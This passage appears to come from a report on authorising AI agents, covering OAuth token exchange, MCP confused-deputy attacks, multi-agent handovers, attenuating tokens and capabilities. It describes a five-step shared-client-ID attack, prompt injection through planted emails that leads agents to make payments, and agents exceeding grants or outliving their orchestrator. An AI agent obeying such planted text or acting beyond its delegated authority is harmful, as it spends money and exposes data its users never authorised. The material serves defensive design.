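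5. The agent presents the new token to the accounting system, which checks the signature, audience, expiry time and scope before carrying out the call.

For the list of unpaid invoices, the contents of the token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-sign-in",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791364200,
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
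}
```

The "iat" and "exp" claims give the times of issue and expiry in seconds, here ten minutes apart. The token lets the invoice agent read invoices in the accounting system on Dana's behalf during those ten minutes. If one agent had passed the task to another, a second "act" claim inside the first could record the earlier agent.

The actor token is optional, but without it the agent can obtain only an impersonation token. If the agent supplies one, the authorisation server still decides whether the new token identifies both parties.

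An agent can easily request more access than it needs, because every scope it lists in a token request applies at every service it lists. Suppose Dana wants the agent to read a customer's address in the sales system and correct it in the accounting system. A single token for "read" and "edit" at both services would carry four rights, but the task needs only two. The agent could avoid this by requesting a separate token for each service.

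The agent can also exchange Dana's subject token more than once, unless the company has made it valid for only one use. At nine o'clock, the agent could exchange it for a token that permits reading invoices, and at half past nine for one that permits refunds. The subject token proves that Dana signed in recently, but not that she asked for either operation.

If the company cancels Dana's subject token, the agent's new token does not automatically stop working, so it matters that the new token is short-lived. In one example by Jones and colleagues, it lasts one minute.

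### Why both sets of rights have to count

As with Microsoft's delegated access, the accounting system should allow an action only if both Dana and the agent have the right to do it. Checking only the agent's rights would let Dana read payroll through the agent, and checking only Dana's would let the agent do things its deployer had forbidden agents to do. Combining both sets of rights would be worse than checking only one, because Dana and the agent would each gain the other's rights.

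But naming both parties in a token does not ensure that anyone applies this rule. Jones and colleagues define how a client requests a token and how the "act" claim identifies the agent, but they leave the tokens' security characteristics outside the standard and set no requirements for the trust arrangements around them. An authorisation server can follow the standard and still issue a token that names Dana and includes a scope she has no right to.

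Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes a test by the company, which sells identity software. Okta built a salary system with three scopes: reading one's own pay, reading everyone's pay and changing pay. Charlie, an engineer, was entitled only to the first. Alice, who plans compensation, was entitled to the first two, and Bob, who works in the finance office, was entitled to all three. For each of them, an agent made three requests, asking for one more scope each time.

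Okta first registered the agent as an ordinary service application that used token exchange. The authorisation server granted all nine requests, including three that exceeded the user's rights. It gave Charlie's agent permission to read and to change every salary in the company, and Alice's agent permission to change them. When Okta gave the agent its own identity and used a different exchange, the server refused those three requests and granted the other six.

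The tokens Okta published suggest that the authorisation server had Charlie's identity but did not compare the requested scope with his rights. The token that let the agent read every salary gave Charlie as its subject. Okta draws a broader conclusion, that the service application bypassed his identity entirely.

Naming the agent was not enough to prevent the problem either. In the safer arrangement, Okta's identity system first issued a signed statement that named Charlie and the agent but still listed the scope for reading everyone's pay. The salary system's authorisation server then refused the agent when it evaluated its policy using those names.

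The test therefore shows that token exchange can give an agent more access than its user has. It is weaker evidence that a company needs Okta's alternative, which Okta helped to design and sells, because another authorisation server could check the requested scope against Charlie's rights even when the agent is registered as a service application.

The accounting system should also check Dana's rights itself when the call arrives. Her rights may change after the authorisation server issues a token, and a scope such as "invoices:read" does not specify which invoices she may see. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further authorisation logic on the server among common mistakes.

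### Confused deputies in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An agent's runtime includes an *MCP client*, which sends tool calls to an *MCP server*, a program that offers the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines the MCP client as an OAuth client and the MCP server as an OAuth resource server. The MCP server often has to call another service, which makes it a potential confused deputy.

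One danger is *token passthrough*. Suppose an MCP server offers invoice tools, and an agent sends it a token that the company issued for the accounting system. The MCP server accepts the token without checking which service it was issued for, and forwards it. Because the token is valid, the accounting system may treat the request as already checked by the MCP server. Its log may also attribute the call to the wrong party. An attacker who steals a token for one service could use an MCP server that skips this check to reach data elsewhere.

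Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (28 July 2026 revision) forbids passthrough. When a client requests a token, it must name the MCP server it wants to call, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. If the MCP server needs to call the accounting system, it must use a separate token from that system's authorisation server. Token exchange is one way to get that token while keeping Dana's name attached to the request.

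The other danger comes from a *shared client identity*. Some MCP servers connect many different clients to an outside service, such as an online file store, but use a single client ID for all of them. An attacker can exploit this in five steps:

1. Dana connects to the file store through the MCP server and consents. The file store places a cookie in her browser to remember that she approved this client ID.
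2. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and gives an address under the attacker's control as the place to send login codes.
3. The attacker sends Dana a link that starts a login for the new client. She clicks it.
4. The file store recognises the cookie and the shared client ID, so it skips the consent screen and sends a code to the MCP server.
5. The MCP server creates its own code and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker trades it for a token and can then reach Dana's files as Dana.

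Dana consented only to her own client using the file store. Because every client behind the MCP server has the same ID, the file store cannot distinguish this new client from hers. As in cross-site request forgery, a genuine cookie arrives with a request that its owner never meant to make.

The July revision requires these MCP servers to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before contacting the outside service. Model Context Protocol also requires the server to keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and its consent page must show the client's name, the requested scopes and the address that will receive the tokens. The server must reject a login if that address differs at all from the registered one.

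Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) does not list either rule among the July changes, so both predate the revision. The revision deprecates *dynamic client registration*, in which a client signs itself up automatically, in favour of a system in which the client's ID is a web address that describes it. Developers can keep using the old method for at least twelve months. Model Context Protocol warns that the shared-identity attack still works against some servers. The new system's web address can show who published a client, but it cannot prove which program on Dana's laptop is receiving the login code, so a malicious program could pose as a well-known one.

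Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to authorisation in the revision and notes that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. For example, if a login response names the authorisation server that sent it, a client must now check that name against the server it meant to use. A client also must not reuse its credentials for one authorisation server with another. These rules help establish who issued a token and for which service, but not whether Dana wanted the refund.

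Many MCP servers may not follow the protocol's authorisation rules. Authorisation is optional, and servers that run on the user's own computer typically take their credentials from the environment instead, which brings back ambient authority. Dhamsania (2026) cautions in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have been updated to match the revisions.

### Cloud services that act for many customers

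This problem arose in cloud services before it arose in AI agents, because one cloud service often has access to thousands of customers' accounts. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, describes a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which scans customers' systems for security problems using broad access that they deliberately gave it. Two researchers reported in February 2024 that, under certain conditions, the scanner could disclose one customer's security findings to unauthorised outsiders, a flaw that Microsoft rated as critical.

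AWS lets resource owners limit such a service with *source conditions*. Suppose a company lets AWS's logging service write to its storage. Without a condition, another AWS customer might be able to direct the same logging service to that storage. The company can add a rule that allows the logging service's calls only when the service is acting for the company's own account, or for one particular resource in it. AWS supplies the account number with the call, so the outside customer cannot fake it.

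AWS also has *forward access sessions*, in which one service calls another using the permissions of the person who made the original request. If that person isn't allowed to read an encrypted file, the first service can't use a forward access session to read it for them. This resembles delegation at Dana's company, because the second service can check both the person's permissions and which service is calling.

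A source condition identifies an account or a resource. Because a whole company may share one account, the condition would not stop one employee from misusing a service to reach a colleague's data. A forwarded session identifies the individual caller, but neither method identifies the task, so an agent that used Dana's forwarded session to issue an unrequested refund would pass both checks.

### Which standards are finished

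Anyone can submit an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A working group may then adopt and revise the draft, and the IETF may eventually approve it as a standard. Token exchange has completed this process, including public review and formal approval, and is a Proposed Standard. It was not written specifically for AI agents.

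Most of the work on agents is at an earlier stage. Hartman counts more than 20 individual submissions on agent identity and authorisation, along with three working groups that deal with parts of the problem. He wrote one of the submissions and treats this activity as support for his approach, but it could equally mean that the participants have not agreed on an approach. The OAuth working group held a series of online meetings in September 2026 on whether some of the standard's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan cautions that discussing a proposal there does not make it a standard.

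The basic vocabulary is still unsettled. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards provide the "act" claim but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token, so companies use their own conventions. His draft would assign one fixed claim in the token to each of the registered application, the person whose authority the agent uses, and the agent itself. This would help the accounting system at Dana's company interpret a token from another company's agent. It is an individual draft, dated 30 April 2026 and due to expire on 1 November unless he renewed it.

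The safer arrangement in Okta's test relied on another draft standard, the *identity assertion grant*. A company's identity system signs a short statement that names the user and the agent. The agent presents the statement to the authorisation server of the application it needs to use, and that server decides whether to issue an access token. In Okta's test, the statements expired after five minutes. The method is useful when many applications trust the same company sign-in, because the company can manage agents' access centrally. Products already use it, although the standard is not finished.

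Infosecurity Magazine argues that no widely adopted protocol yet lets one organisation's agent prove its identity to another. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, published version 0.1 of their Personal Agent Protocol in October 2026. According to Help Net Security, the protocol lets a business verify which agent is calling and issue a session that only that agent can use.

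NIST has not settled this question either. The standards under consideration in its February 2026 concept paper include OAuth and SPIFFE, a system for giving programs cryptographic identities. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* reports that proposed NIST design principles call for distinct agent identities, limited permissions and human oversight of sensitive operations.

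| Work | What it provides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Tokens that can name both a person and an agent | Approved as a Proposed Standard |
| MCP authorisation rules | Checks on who may use a token and where | Published specification, with authorisation optional |
| Identity assertion grant | Company sign-in that covers agents across applications | Draft, already in products |
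| OAuth Actor Profile | A consistent way to name the agent in a token | Individual draft |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Sign-in for consumers' agents at other companies | Draft 0.1 |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Guidance for organisations | Concept paper and proposed principles |

### Scopes are usually wider than tasks

Suppose every system at Dana's company followed all these rules. The token's scope, *S*, would then stand in for Dana's grant, *G*, and the agent could do whatever lies in

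*S* ∩ *R* ∩ *O* ∩ *H*

where *R* is Dana's rights, *O* is the owner's policy and *H* is the account's privileges. The excess access would be

(*S* \ *G*) ∩ *R* ∩ *O* ∩ *H*

where *S* \ *G* means everything in the scope that Dana did not grant. None of it would come from the gap of five, because those operations are outside *R*. But if the scope covered all three of Dana's rights, the excess would include editing invoices and issuing refunds, which is the whole gap of two. A scope of "invoices:read" would close that gap, though it would still let the agent read other customers' invoices.

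Checking the requester's rights protects a company least when the requester is senior, as Bob's results in Okta's test illustrate. Bob was entitled to all three scopes, so the authorisation server granted his agent all of them under both arrangements. Okta treats this as the correct outcome, and it is correct as a test of Bob's rights. But if Bob had asked only to see his own pay, an agent that requested the scope for changing pay would still have received a token that let it change anyone's salary.

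MCP clients face this difficulty whenever they connect to a new server. If the server does not specify which scopes an operation needs, the client falls back to requesting every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol explains that general-purpose clients typically lack the specialised knowledge to choose among them. This leaves the choice to the authorisation server and the user, who may see only a long list of permissions on a consent screen. Servers are supposed to keep the advertised list short, but publishing every possible scope is another common mistake.

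The protocol also lets a client request more access when it needs it, which is called *step-up authorisation*. The client is supposed to request the new scopes together with those it requested before, so that it keeps permissions it still needs. Suppose Dana asks for a list of invoices at nine and a refund at eleven. If she asks for another list at two, the agent may still hold a token that permits refunds. Tabata describes keeping the earlier scopes as a way to support long-running work, which is reasonable because constant requests for consent would be tiresome. But the scope then covers everything Dana has asked for that day, not just the current task.

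Measurements suggest that matching permissions to tasks is difficult for both people and language models. The people who set permissions for GitHub workflows in advance almost always allowed too much. A language model could choose the scope from Dana's sentence, but it would have to work out what a brief request covers, and Claude Code's classifier often got that wrong. Nobody tested that classifier on choosing OAuth scopes, so the error rates there could be quite different.

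Hartman proposes a *credential broker*, a separate service that gives an agent a token for one operation at a time. In his example, an agent that needs to read performance data receives a read-only token that expires after 60 seconds. An attacker who takes over the agent in that minute cannot use the token to reach the company's database or send messages. However, the broker evaluates a task description that the agent writes. An overeager agent could sincerely describe the unrequested refund as part of Dana's task, receive a token for it, and issue the refund before the token expires.

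Narrow tokens can also combine to give an agent broad access. An agent with one token for reading invoices and another for sending email could send a customer's invoices to an outsider, even though each token is reasonable by itself. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identify two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation: limits on this accumulation, and enforcement while the agent is running.

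An OAuth extension called *rich authorisation requests* lets a client describe the access it wants in more detail than a scope allows, using structured data that could include an invoice number and an amount. Help Net Security gives the example of a shopping agent that may browse and place orders but may not change account settings or payment methods. That is still a general permission to shop rather than permission to buy one particular pair of shoes. A company could also use the extension to issue the single-refund token for invoice 4417 described earlier, provided the details came from Dana, for instance through a form the agent cannot fill in.

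## What happens to a grant when one agent passes the task to another?

Companies often split a task among several agents. An *orchestrator* agent divides the task and hands parts of it to *sub-agents*, which may use their own accounts and credentials. The requester's grant can be lost at any of these handovers.

Suppose Dana's company moves the privilege of paying invoices from her agent to a separate payments agent with its own account. The controller approves in advance any payment under $500 that a purchasing clerk requests. Dana then asks again for her customer's unpaid invoices. This customer also sells to the company, so the ledger contains both bills the customer owes and bills the company owes the customer.

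1. Dana's agent finds three unpaid invoices, but payments may have arrived that morning. It asks the payments agent to "sort out the open invoices for this customer".
2. The payments agent finds a $480 bill that the company owes the customer.
3. It calls the accounting system with its own credential and asks to pay the bill.
4. The accounting system confirms that the payments agent may pay invoices, that the bill is genuine and that the amount is under $500. It sends the money.

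Dana wanted a list and has no right to pay anyone. Her message to the first agent included a read-only limit, but that agent left the limit out of the instruction it passed to the payments agent. The accounting system received a valid credential and a plausible request, since the payments agent's job is to pay small, genuine bills. The company had separated the two agents as a precaution, but the first agent could still cause a payment by asking the payments agent to make one.

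An outsider can exploit the same weakness. In an example by Surapani and colleagues, a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices in an email inbox. One email contains planted text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading, and the sub-agent's tool makes the payment with a valid credential. The service receiving the call can identify the caller but cannot detect that an email caused the orchestrator to exceed its grant.

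The example is invented, but Surapani and colleagues find a similar gap in the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents. A company can permit one agent to call another, but the second agent works with its own role's permissions, not a narrowed version of the permissions the user delegated.

Handovers can also lose information without an attack. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a contractor who asks a chatbot to book a trip. The chatbot passes on the request without the departure city or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the contractor is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. This case is hypothetical too, but the report cites a study in which poor coordination between agents accounted for roughly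 a third of failures.

### Why a sub-agent obeys the orchestrator

A sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a chatbot would receive a person's message. Reid and colleagues explain that developers generally don't train language models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so a sub-agent tends to treat the instruction as authorised. This usually works, because most instructions from an orchestrator serve a real request. But it also means that an agent without a privilege can use it through an agent that has it. In some systems, an agent can launch a new agent with permissions that the first agent lacks.

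The payments agent is a confused deputy here, and its immediate requester is another agent. If it checked only whether Dana's agent may request payments, it would not find out what Dana is allowed to do.

When an agent in Claude Code delegates a task, Anthropic runs a classifier that can block the handover. According to InfoQ (2026), this classifier compares the delegated task with what the user wanted before the sub-agent starts. That is a good time to compare them, because the sub-agent may never see the user's own words. A second classifier runs when the sub-agent returns its result, but it can only warn.

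If Dana's agent had written "pay the open invoices", an outbound check could have flagged the mismatch with her request for a list. "Sort out the open invoices" is harder to flag, because it might mean finding out which ones are still open. The outbound check also cannot catch a problem that starts later, for example if the sub-agent reads a malicious email while working. The return check might detect the payment, but the money would already have gone.

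Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text with a form that has fixed fields. Fields for the operation and the invoice numbers would have made Dana's agent specify "read", and the payments agent could have rejected the form if a field was blank. But an agent that has followed a planted instruction could still fill in "pay". Surapani and colleagues therefore want the receiving agent to verify who is calling and apply its own policy before it accepts a task, and again before it uses a tool. They also want the task's limits to be passed on with it.

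### How attenuation limits each handover

*Attenuation* means passing on authority that is never wider than the authority received. Let *A*₀ be the set of actions that Dana's agent may take on her authority, before considering what its account can do. In the earlier notation, this is *G* ∩ *R* ∩ *O*. At handover number *i*, the sending agent chooses a set *D*ᵢ to pass on, and the receiving agent gets

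*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *D*ᵢ

so that

*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ …

where ⊇ means "contains or equals". If the sender includes something in *D*ᵢ that it did not receive, the intersection removes it. Suppose one of the three invoices is old, and the payments agent has to ask an archive agent for it:

| Agent | Authority for Dana's task | What its own account can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's agent | *A*₀: read this customer's invoices | Seven things, including deleting records |
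| Payments agent | *A*₁: read three of those invoices, until 09:10 | Read and pay invoices |
| Archive agent | *A*₂: read one of the three, until 09:10 | Read and delete archived invoices |

The payments agent's account can pay invoices, but payment is not in *A*₁, so the agent may not pay one for Dana.

Attenuation does not require an agent to narrow the grant it passes on. Dana's agent could pass on all of *A*₀, including access to invoices that the payments agent does not need. Attenuation also does not correct a grant that was too wide at the start. If the first token permitted refunds, every later token could permit them too.

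The payments agent also keeps its own credential. If the accounting system accepts that credential alone, the agent can ignore the limits it received and pay the bill anyway. To prevent this, the system has to require proof of authority for each payment, whether from an entitled requester or from a standing duty such as paying the monthly rent.

### Tokens with added restrictions

Some tokens let any holder add restrictions but not remove them. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret and a piece of text into a short code called a tag. Anyone who knows the secret can recompute the tag, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret from the tag.

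At Dana's company, the sign-in system and the accounting system would share a secret key, *K*. The sign-in system writes a message *m* identifying Dana's request and permitting the reading of her customer's invoices, and calculates

*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *m*)

where HMAC is the keyed hash. To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "only these three invoices", Dana's agent uses the previous tag as the secret:

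*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)

It gives the payments agent *m*, *c*₁ and *t*₁, but not *t*₀. The payments agent could add another restriction in the same way before passing the token to the archive agent. When the accounting system receives the token, it starts from *K*, recalculates the tags in order and compares the last one with the tag it received. It also checks the call against every restriction. The payments agent cannot remove *c*₁, because it would need *t*₀ to produce a valid tag for a token without *c*₁.

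An agent can narrow the token, and the accounting system can verify it, without contacting the sign-in system. However, the accounting system knows *K*, so it could create tokens itself. *Biscuit*, a later design, uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can produce. It also expresses restrictions as logical rules.

A system can also keep a signed history of the handovers. In the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which Surapani and colleagues review, each agent adds a signed entry to a chain that begins with a person's authorisation. A valid chain proves that the holders of certain keys passed authority along, but not that Dana intended a particular call, because a language model interpreted her instruction before making the call. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography cannot solve this problem.

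### Two requesters, cancelled tasks and abandoned jobs

A chain of narrower tokens works best when one person makes one request. Suppose the payments agent is also working for Omar, a purchasing clerk who has asked it to pay a supplier. If the agent combines the two grants, Dana's request could lead to a payment that only Omar may request. If it uses only what the grants have in common, it can do nothing, because they don't overlap.

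The agent can avoid both problems by using a separate token for each call. But a summary that draws on both tasks could still show Dana information from Omar's task that she may not be entitled to see. Keeping their conversations apart would help. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models summarizing meetings leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

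Cancelling a task is also difficult. If Dana withdraws her request at 09:05, the payments agent still has a token that is valid until 09:10, and an accounting system that verifies tokens offline will continue to accept it. The system could check a list of cancelled tokens before each call, but it would then need a connection to whoever keeps the list. Shorter expiry times reduce the risk, but a token may then expire halfway through legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking people to reauthorise too often encourages them to give broad, lasting approvals. They also list stopping sub-agents and calls already in progress as an unresolved problem.

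The report by Reid and colleagues describes a hypothetical purchase in which an agent acts on an outdated spending limit. A manager authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The buyer cannot simply reverse the purchase because the seller is another company. The report recommends checking authority again at the moment of commitment and allowing a cooling-off period before the deal takes effect.

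Reid and colleagues describe how sub-agents can keep running, unseen, after someone shuts down the orchestrator that started them. They recommend that an orchestrator shut down its sub-agents when it stops, and that companies set time limits on agents in case that fails.

If Dana asks for a weekly check of her customer's invoices and then resigns, the check no longer has a requester with rights in the ledger. The company should stop the check unless someone in finance adopts it as a standing duty, because a schedule doesn't gain standing authority by running unnoticed.

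### Which requirements existing systems meet

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) asked whether existing systems could limit an agent even if an attacker controlled everything its model wrote. They set eight requirements and compared nine standards against them, using their own reading of the specifications.

| Requirement | Standards that meet it directly |
|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
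| Only narrow authority at each handover | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tie a credential to its holder | SPIFFE and two extensions of OAuth |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Five of the nine, including OAuth and MCP |
| Replace keys automatically | SPIFFE |
| Make a cancellation take effect promptly everywhere | None |
| Keep a complete record that reveals tampering | None |
| Make decisions outside the model | OAuth, macaroons, Biscuit |

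No standard fully meets all eight, though several partly meet some of them. The ratings need some caution because Dantuluri and Sundi credit three standards with making decisions outside the model, but also write that none of the standards mandates this. They also rate MCP twice, and the two ratings differ on key replacement, cancellation and records.

They also examined three popular *agent frameworks* (software libraries for building agents). They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a language model, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any requirement by default. Developers can add their own checks, so agents built with these frameworks are not necessarily unsafe, and none of the frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

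Dantuluri and Sundi built a credential broker that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every tool call. The broker must stay available throughout, so it lacks the offline advantage of macaroons, but it can cancel a token and every token derived from it. Across 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised sub-agent could take an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 without it. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

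The contrast between 1.5 and 8,100 is largely due to how the test was set up. The sub-agent without the broker had a credential for everything, while the broker received a correct description of each task, so nobody had to work out the right limits from a sentence like Dana's. In another test, the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but any properly implemented signature check would reject almost all random or altered tokens. The broker could not stop an attacker who could pose as the agent a token belonged to.

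The test does show that checking tokens need not slow agents down noticeably. Dantuluri and Sundi have not tried the broker with a live model or released its code. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

### What the record should contain

If the payments agent pays the $480 bill, someone at Dana's company will eventually want to know why, and the answer they get will depend on what the company recorded at the time.

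| Question | Full record | Log that names only the service account |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Dana, at 09:00, for a list of one customer's unpaid invoices | No entry |
| Which account acted? | The payments agent's account, on an instruction from Dana's agent | The payments agent's account |
| Whose resource was it? | Finance's ledger and the company's money | The invoice number, but no owner |
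| What was approved? | The controller approved small payments in advance, but only for purchasing clerks | No entry |
| On whose authority? | Dana's, which covered only reading | No entry |
| What happened? | The system paid $480 at 09:06 | The system paid $480 at 09:06 |

An auditor with the full record could see at once that Dana's authority did not cover the payment and that the controller's approval did not apply to her. In the shorter log, the payment looks routine.

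Surapani and colleagues also recommend recording each tool's inputs and outputs, the limits in force at each handover, and the rule behind each decision. They describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks an assistant to summarise her meetings, and an invitation contains a request to email her salary details to an outsider. The system refuses because she delegated only permission to read her calendar and because the request came from an untrusted source. It records both reasons so that she can review the refusal and either confirm it or allow the action once.

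The agents must not be able to alter these records. A common safeguard is to include in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the sequence. Detailed logs create a privacy risk because they may contain payroll data or customers' messages. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting or removing sensitive fields.

When agents from two companies work together, each company usually has only its own part of the history. Reid and colleagues propose shared identities for agents and a common log in which each company signs its own entries. A signature commits the company to its version of events but does not prove that version is true.

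Even a complete record may not show one decisive mistake. Dana's agent wrote a vague instruction, the payments agent interpreted it broadly, and the deployer let the payments agent act without proof of who had asked. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility to roles in advance, so it does not depend entirely on finding a single culprit afterwards.

Many companies don't appear to have records this good. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

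### Who answers for the agent

1Password, which makes a password manager, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that agents at about four in ten organisations could reach data they weren't approved to access. Forty percent of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended. One network administrator said an agent's expired credential caused a major outage, which took a long time to trace because audit trails for non-human accounts were "basically nonexistent".

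Respondents disagreed about who is accountable when an agent causes harm. According to Help Net Security, 65% thought responsibility should lie with someone other than the person who currently has it, and 5% held the agent itself accountable.

1Password has a commercial interest in these findings. It has products for finding and managing developers' credentials, according to SecurityBrief US, and is building a broker that links each credential to an agent and to the person who authorised it. The survey also recorded what staff believed about their agents' access rather than measuring it directly. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) similarly reports that fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say what their agents could access or were authorised to do, though Okta has much the same commercial interest.

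Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, told Help Net Security that accountability should rest with whoever authorised the agent's access, regardless of who typed the prompt. This is sensible for the $480 payment, because Dana asked only for a list and someone else had decided that the payments agent could pay bills on another agent's instruction alone. But it goes too far as a general rule. If Omar knowingly asked the agent to pay a fake bill, he would be responsible for the fraud, even if an administrator had given the agent too much access.

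## Can the problem be designed out by tying permission to each request?

A company would have fewer disputes about blame if its agent could use only the authority that came with each request. After Tymshare lost its billing records, Hardy decided that operating systems should work this way. His solution, the capability, stops the attack on Tymshare's compiler. It does not stop an outsider from influencing what a program does with its own authority, and language models are especially vulnerable to such influence.

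### How capabilities protect the billing file

A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. A file name only identifies the file. Anyone can type (SYSX)BILL, whether or not they may write to it. With capabilities, Tymshare's compiler would work like this:

1. When staff install the compiler, they give it a capability to write to the statistics file.
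2. A user who runs the compiler supplies a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output.
3. The compiler writes the debugging output through the user's capability and the statistics through its own.

A user who wants to overwrite the billing records has nothing to supply in the second step, because the compiler no longer accepts file names and nobody gave this user a capability for the billing file. The compiler does not have one either. It does not have to work out whose authority applies to each write, because every capability carries its own permission. Someone with legitimate access to another file in SYSX could still send output there.

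Hardy later worked on KeyKOS, an operating system that uses capabilities throughout. He had feared capabilities would fill most of the computer's storage, but he reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. Most companies today would have to add capabilities to existing systems.

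The best-known defence of the idea is *Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 technical report by Miller, Yee and Shapiro. They call the central property of capabilities "no designation without authority", meaning that a program cannot refer to a resource it has no permission to use. Access control lists cannot have this property, because programs must refer to resources by names that exist separately from the permissions. Miller and colleagues conclude that capabilities are much better at supporting least privilege and avoiding confused deputies.

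They also answer the objection that nobody can take a capability back. To lend the payments agent access to an invoice, Dana's agent can create a *forwarder*, a small program that passes messages on to the invoice, and give the payments agent a capability for the forwarder alone. When Dana's agent tells the forwarder to stop, the payments agent loses access, and so does any other agent that received the capability from it.

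Each of Dana's requests could come with its own capability, like the single-refund token for invoice 4417. An agent that started each task with nothing else could not issue a refund she never requested. But if the agent also keeps capabilities for the nightly check and for other people's tasks, it can use one of those instead. Gallo argues in *Proof-of-Continuity* that capabilities prevent the classic confusion within a single call, but that a capability works like any other credential when a program keeps it and uses it outside the request that supplied it.

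### Attacks that name no resource

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) used mathematics to test the claim made for capabilities. They designed a small programming language in which each part of a program runs with one party's authority and each storage location has an owner. They then defined what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks.

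Let *P*[*c*] be a program into which an attacker has inserted the commands *c*, and let val(*r*, *P*[*c*]) be the value in location *r* when the program finishes. The program is free of these attacks if, for all commands *c* and every location *r* that the attacker would like to change, at least one of two conditions holds:

- **The attacker has no control.** For any other commands *c*′, val(*r*, *P*[*c*]) = val(*r*, *P*[*c*′]).
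- **The attacker needs no deputy.** There are commands *c*″ that the attacker could run alone, with only the attacker's own authority, that would leave the same value in *r*.

The definition covers changes to data but not disclosure, so it would not apply to an agent that reads payroll for Dana. It also compares the result with what the attacker could do personally, not with what a requester authorized, so it would not cover the unrequested refund.

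Rajani and colleagues use a simplified compiler as their example of *explicit designation*, in which the attacker supplies the reference to the target. The caller stores a reference to an output file, and the compiler writes to that file. With ordinary access control, the caller can store a reference to a protected file, and the compiler will overwrite that file. In a capability system, the caller cannot obtain a reference that permits writing to the protected file. The caller could have written directly to any file it can supply, so the second condition holds.

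In the next example, the attacker supplies no reference. A trusted program copies a number from a location the attacker can change into a protected location the attacker cannot change. The protected location ends up with whatever number the attacker stored, whether 41 or 42. Both conditions fail. Capabilities do not help, because the trusted program already holds the reference to the protected location and uses it exactly where its programmer intended.

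The attacker may not need to supply the number. In a third example, the trusted program writes 41 if a switch is on and 42 if it is off. Both numbers are part of the trusted program, but the attacker controls the switch and so chooses which one it writes.

The same difficulty could arise when an agent issues a refund. Suppose Dana tells it to refund the duplicate payment that her customer describes in an email, and gives it a capability for refunds to that customer. The duplicate payment was $480, but the customer writes $4,800. If the agent refunds that amount, the customer has determined the size of the refund without naming an account or using a capability.

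Capabilities can rule out all such attacks in this language, but only if neither the trusted code nor the computer's initial memory contains a reference to anything the attacker wants to change. A deputy that met this condition could not do the privileged work it exists to do. Rajani and colleagues accept that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

A defender of capabilities could reply that the copying program is not a confused deputy, because Karp's one-line definition requires someone else to have designated the resource, and here only the programmer chose the location. Rajani and colleagues count it as one because a party without permission determined a protected value. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides could agree on what the program does. The company in the refund example loses the extra $4,320 under either definition.

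### Tracking where values come from

*Provenance tracking* can stop the attacks that capabilities miss. The system attaches a label to each value, showing the least trusted party whose data contributed to it. If a program calculates *z* from *x* and *y*, then

*L*(*z*) = *L*(*x*) ⊓ *L*(*y*)

where *L* is the label and ⊓ selects the highest level of trust that is no higher than either of the two. Before the program writes a value to a location, the system checks that the label is at least as trusted as the location's owner. In the copying example, the number 42 carries the attacker's label, so the system refuses to write it to the protected location.

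Tracking copied values does not stop the attack with the switch, because 41 and 42 both come from trusted code. Full tracking also labels the program's current position, so everything the program writes while it follows a branch that the attacker's switch selected carries the attacker's label.

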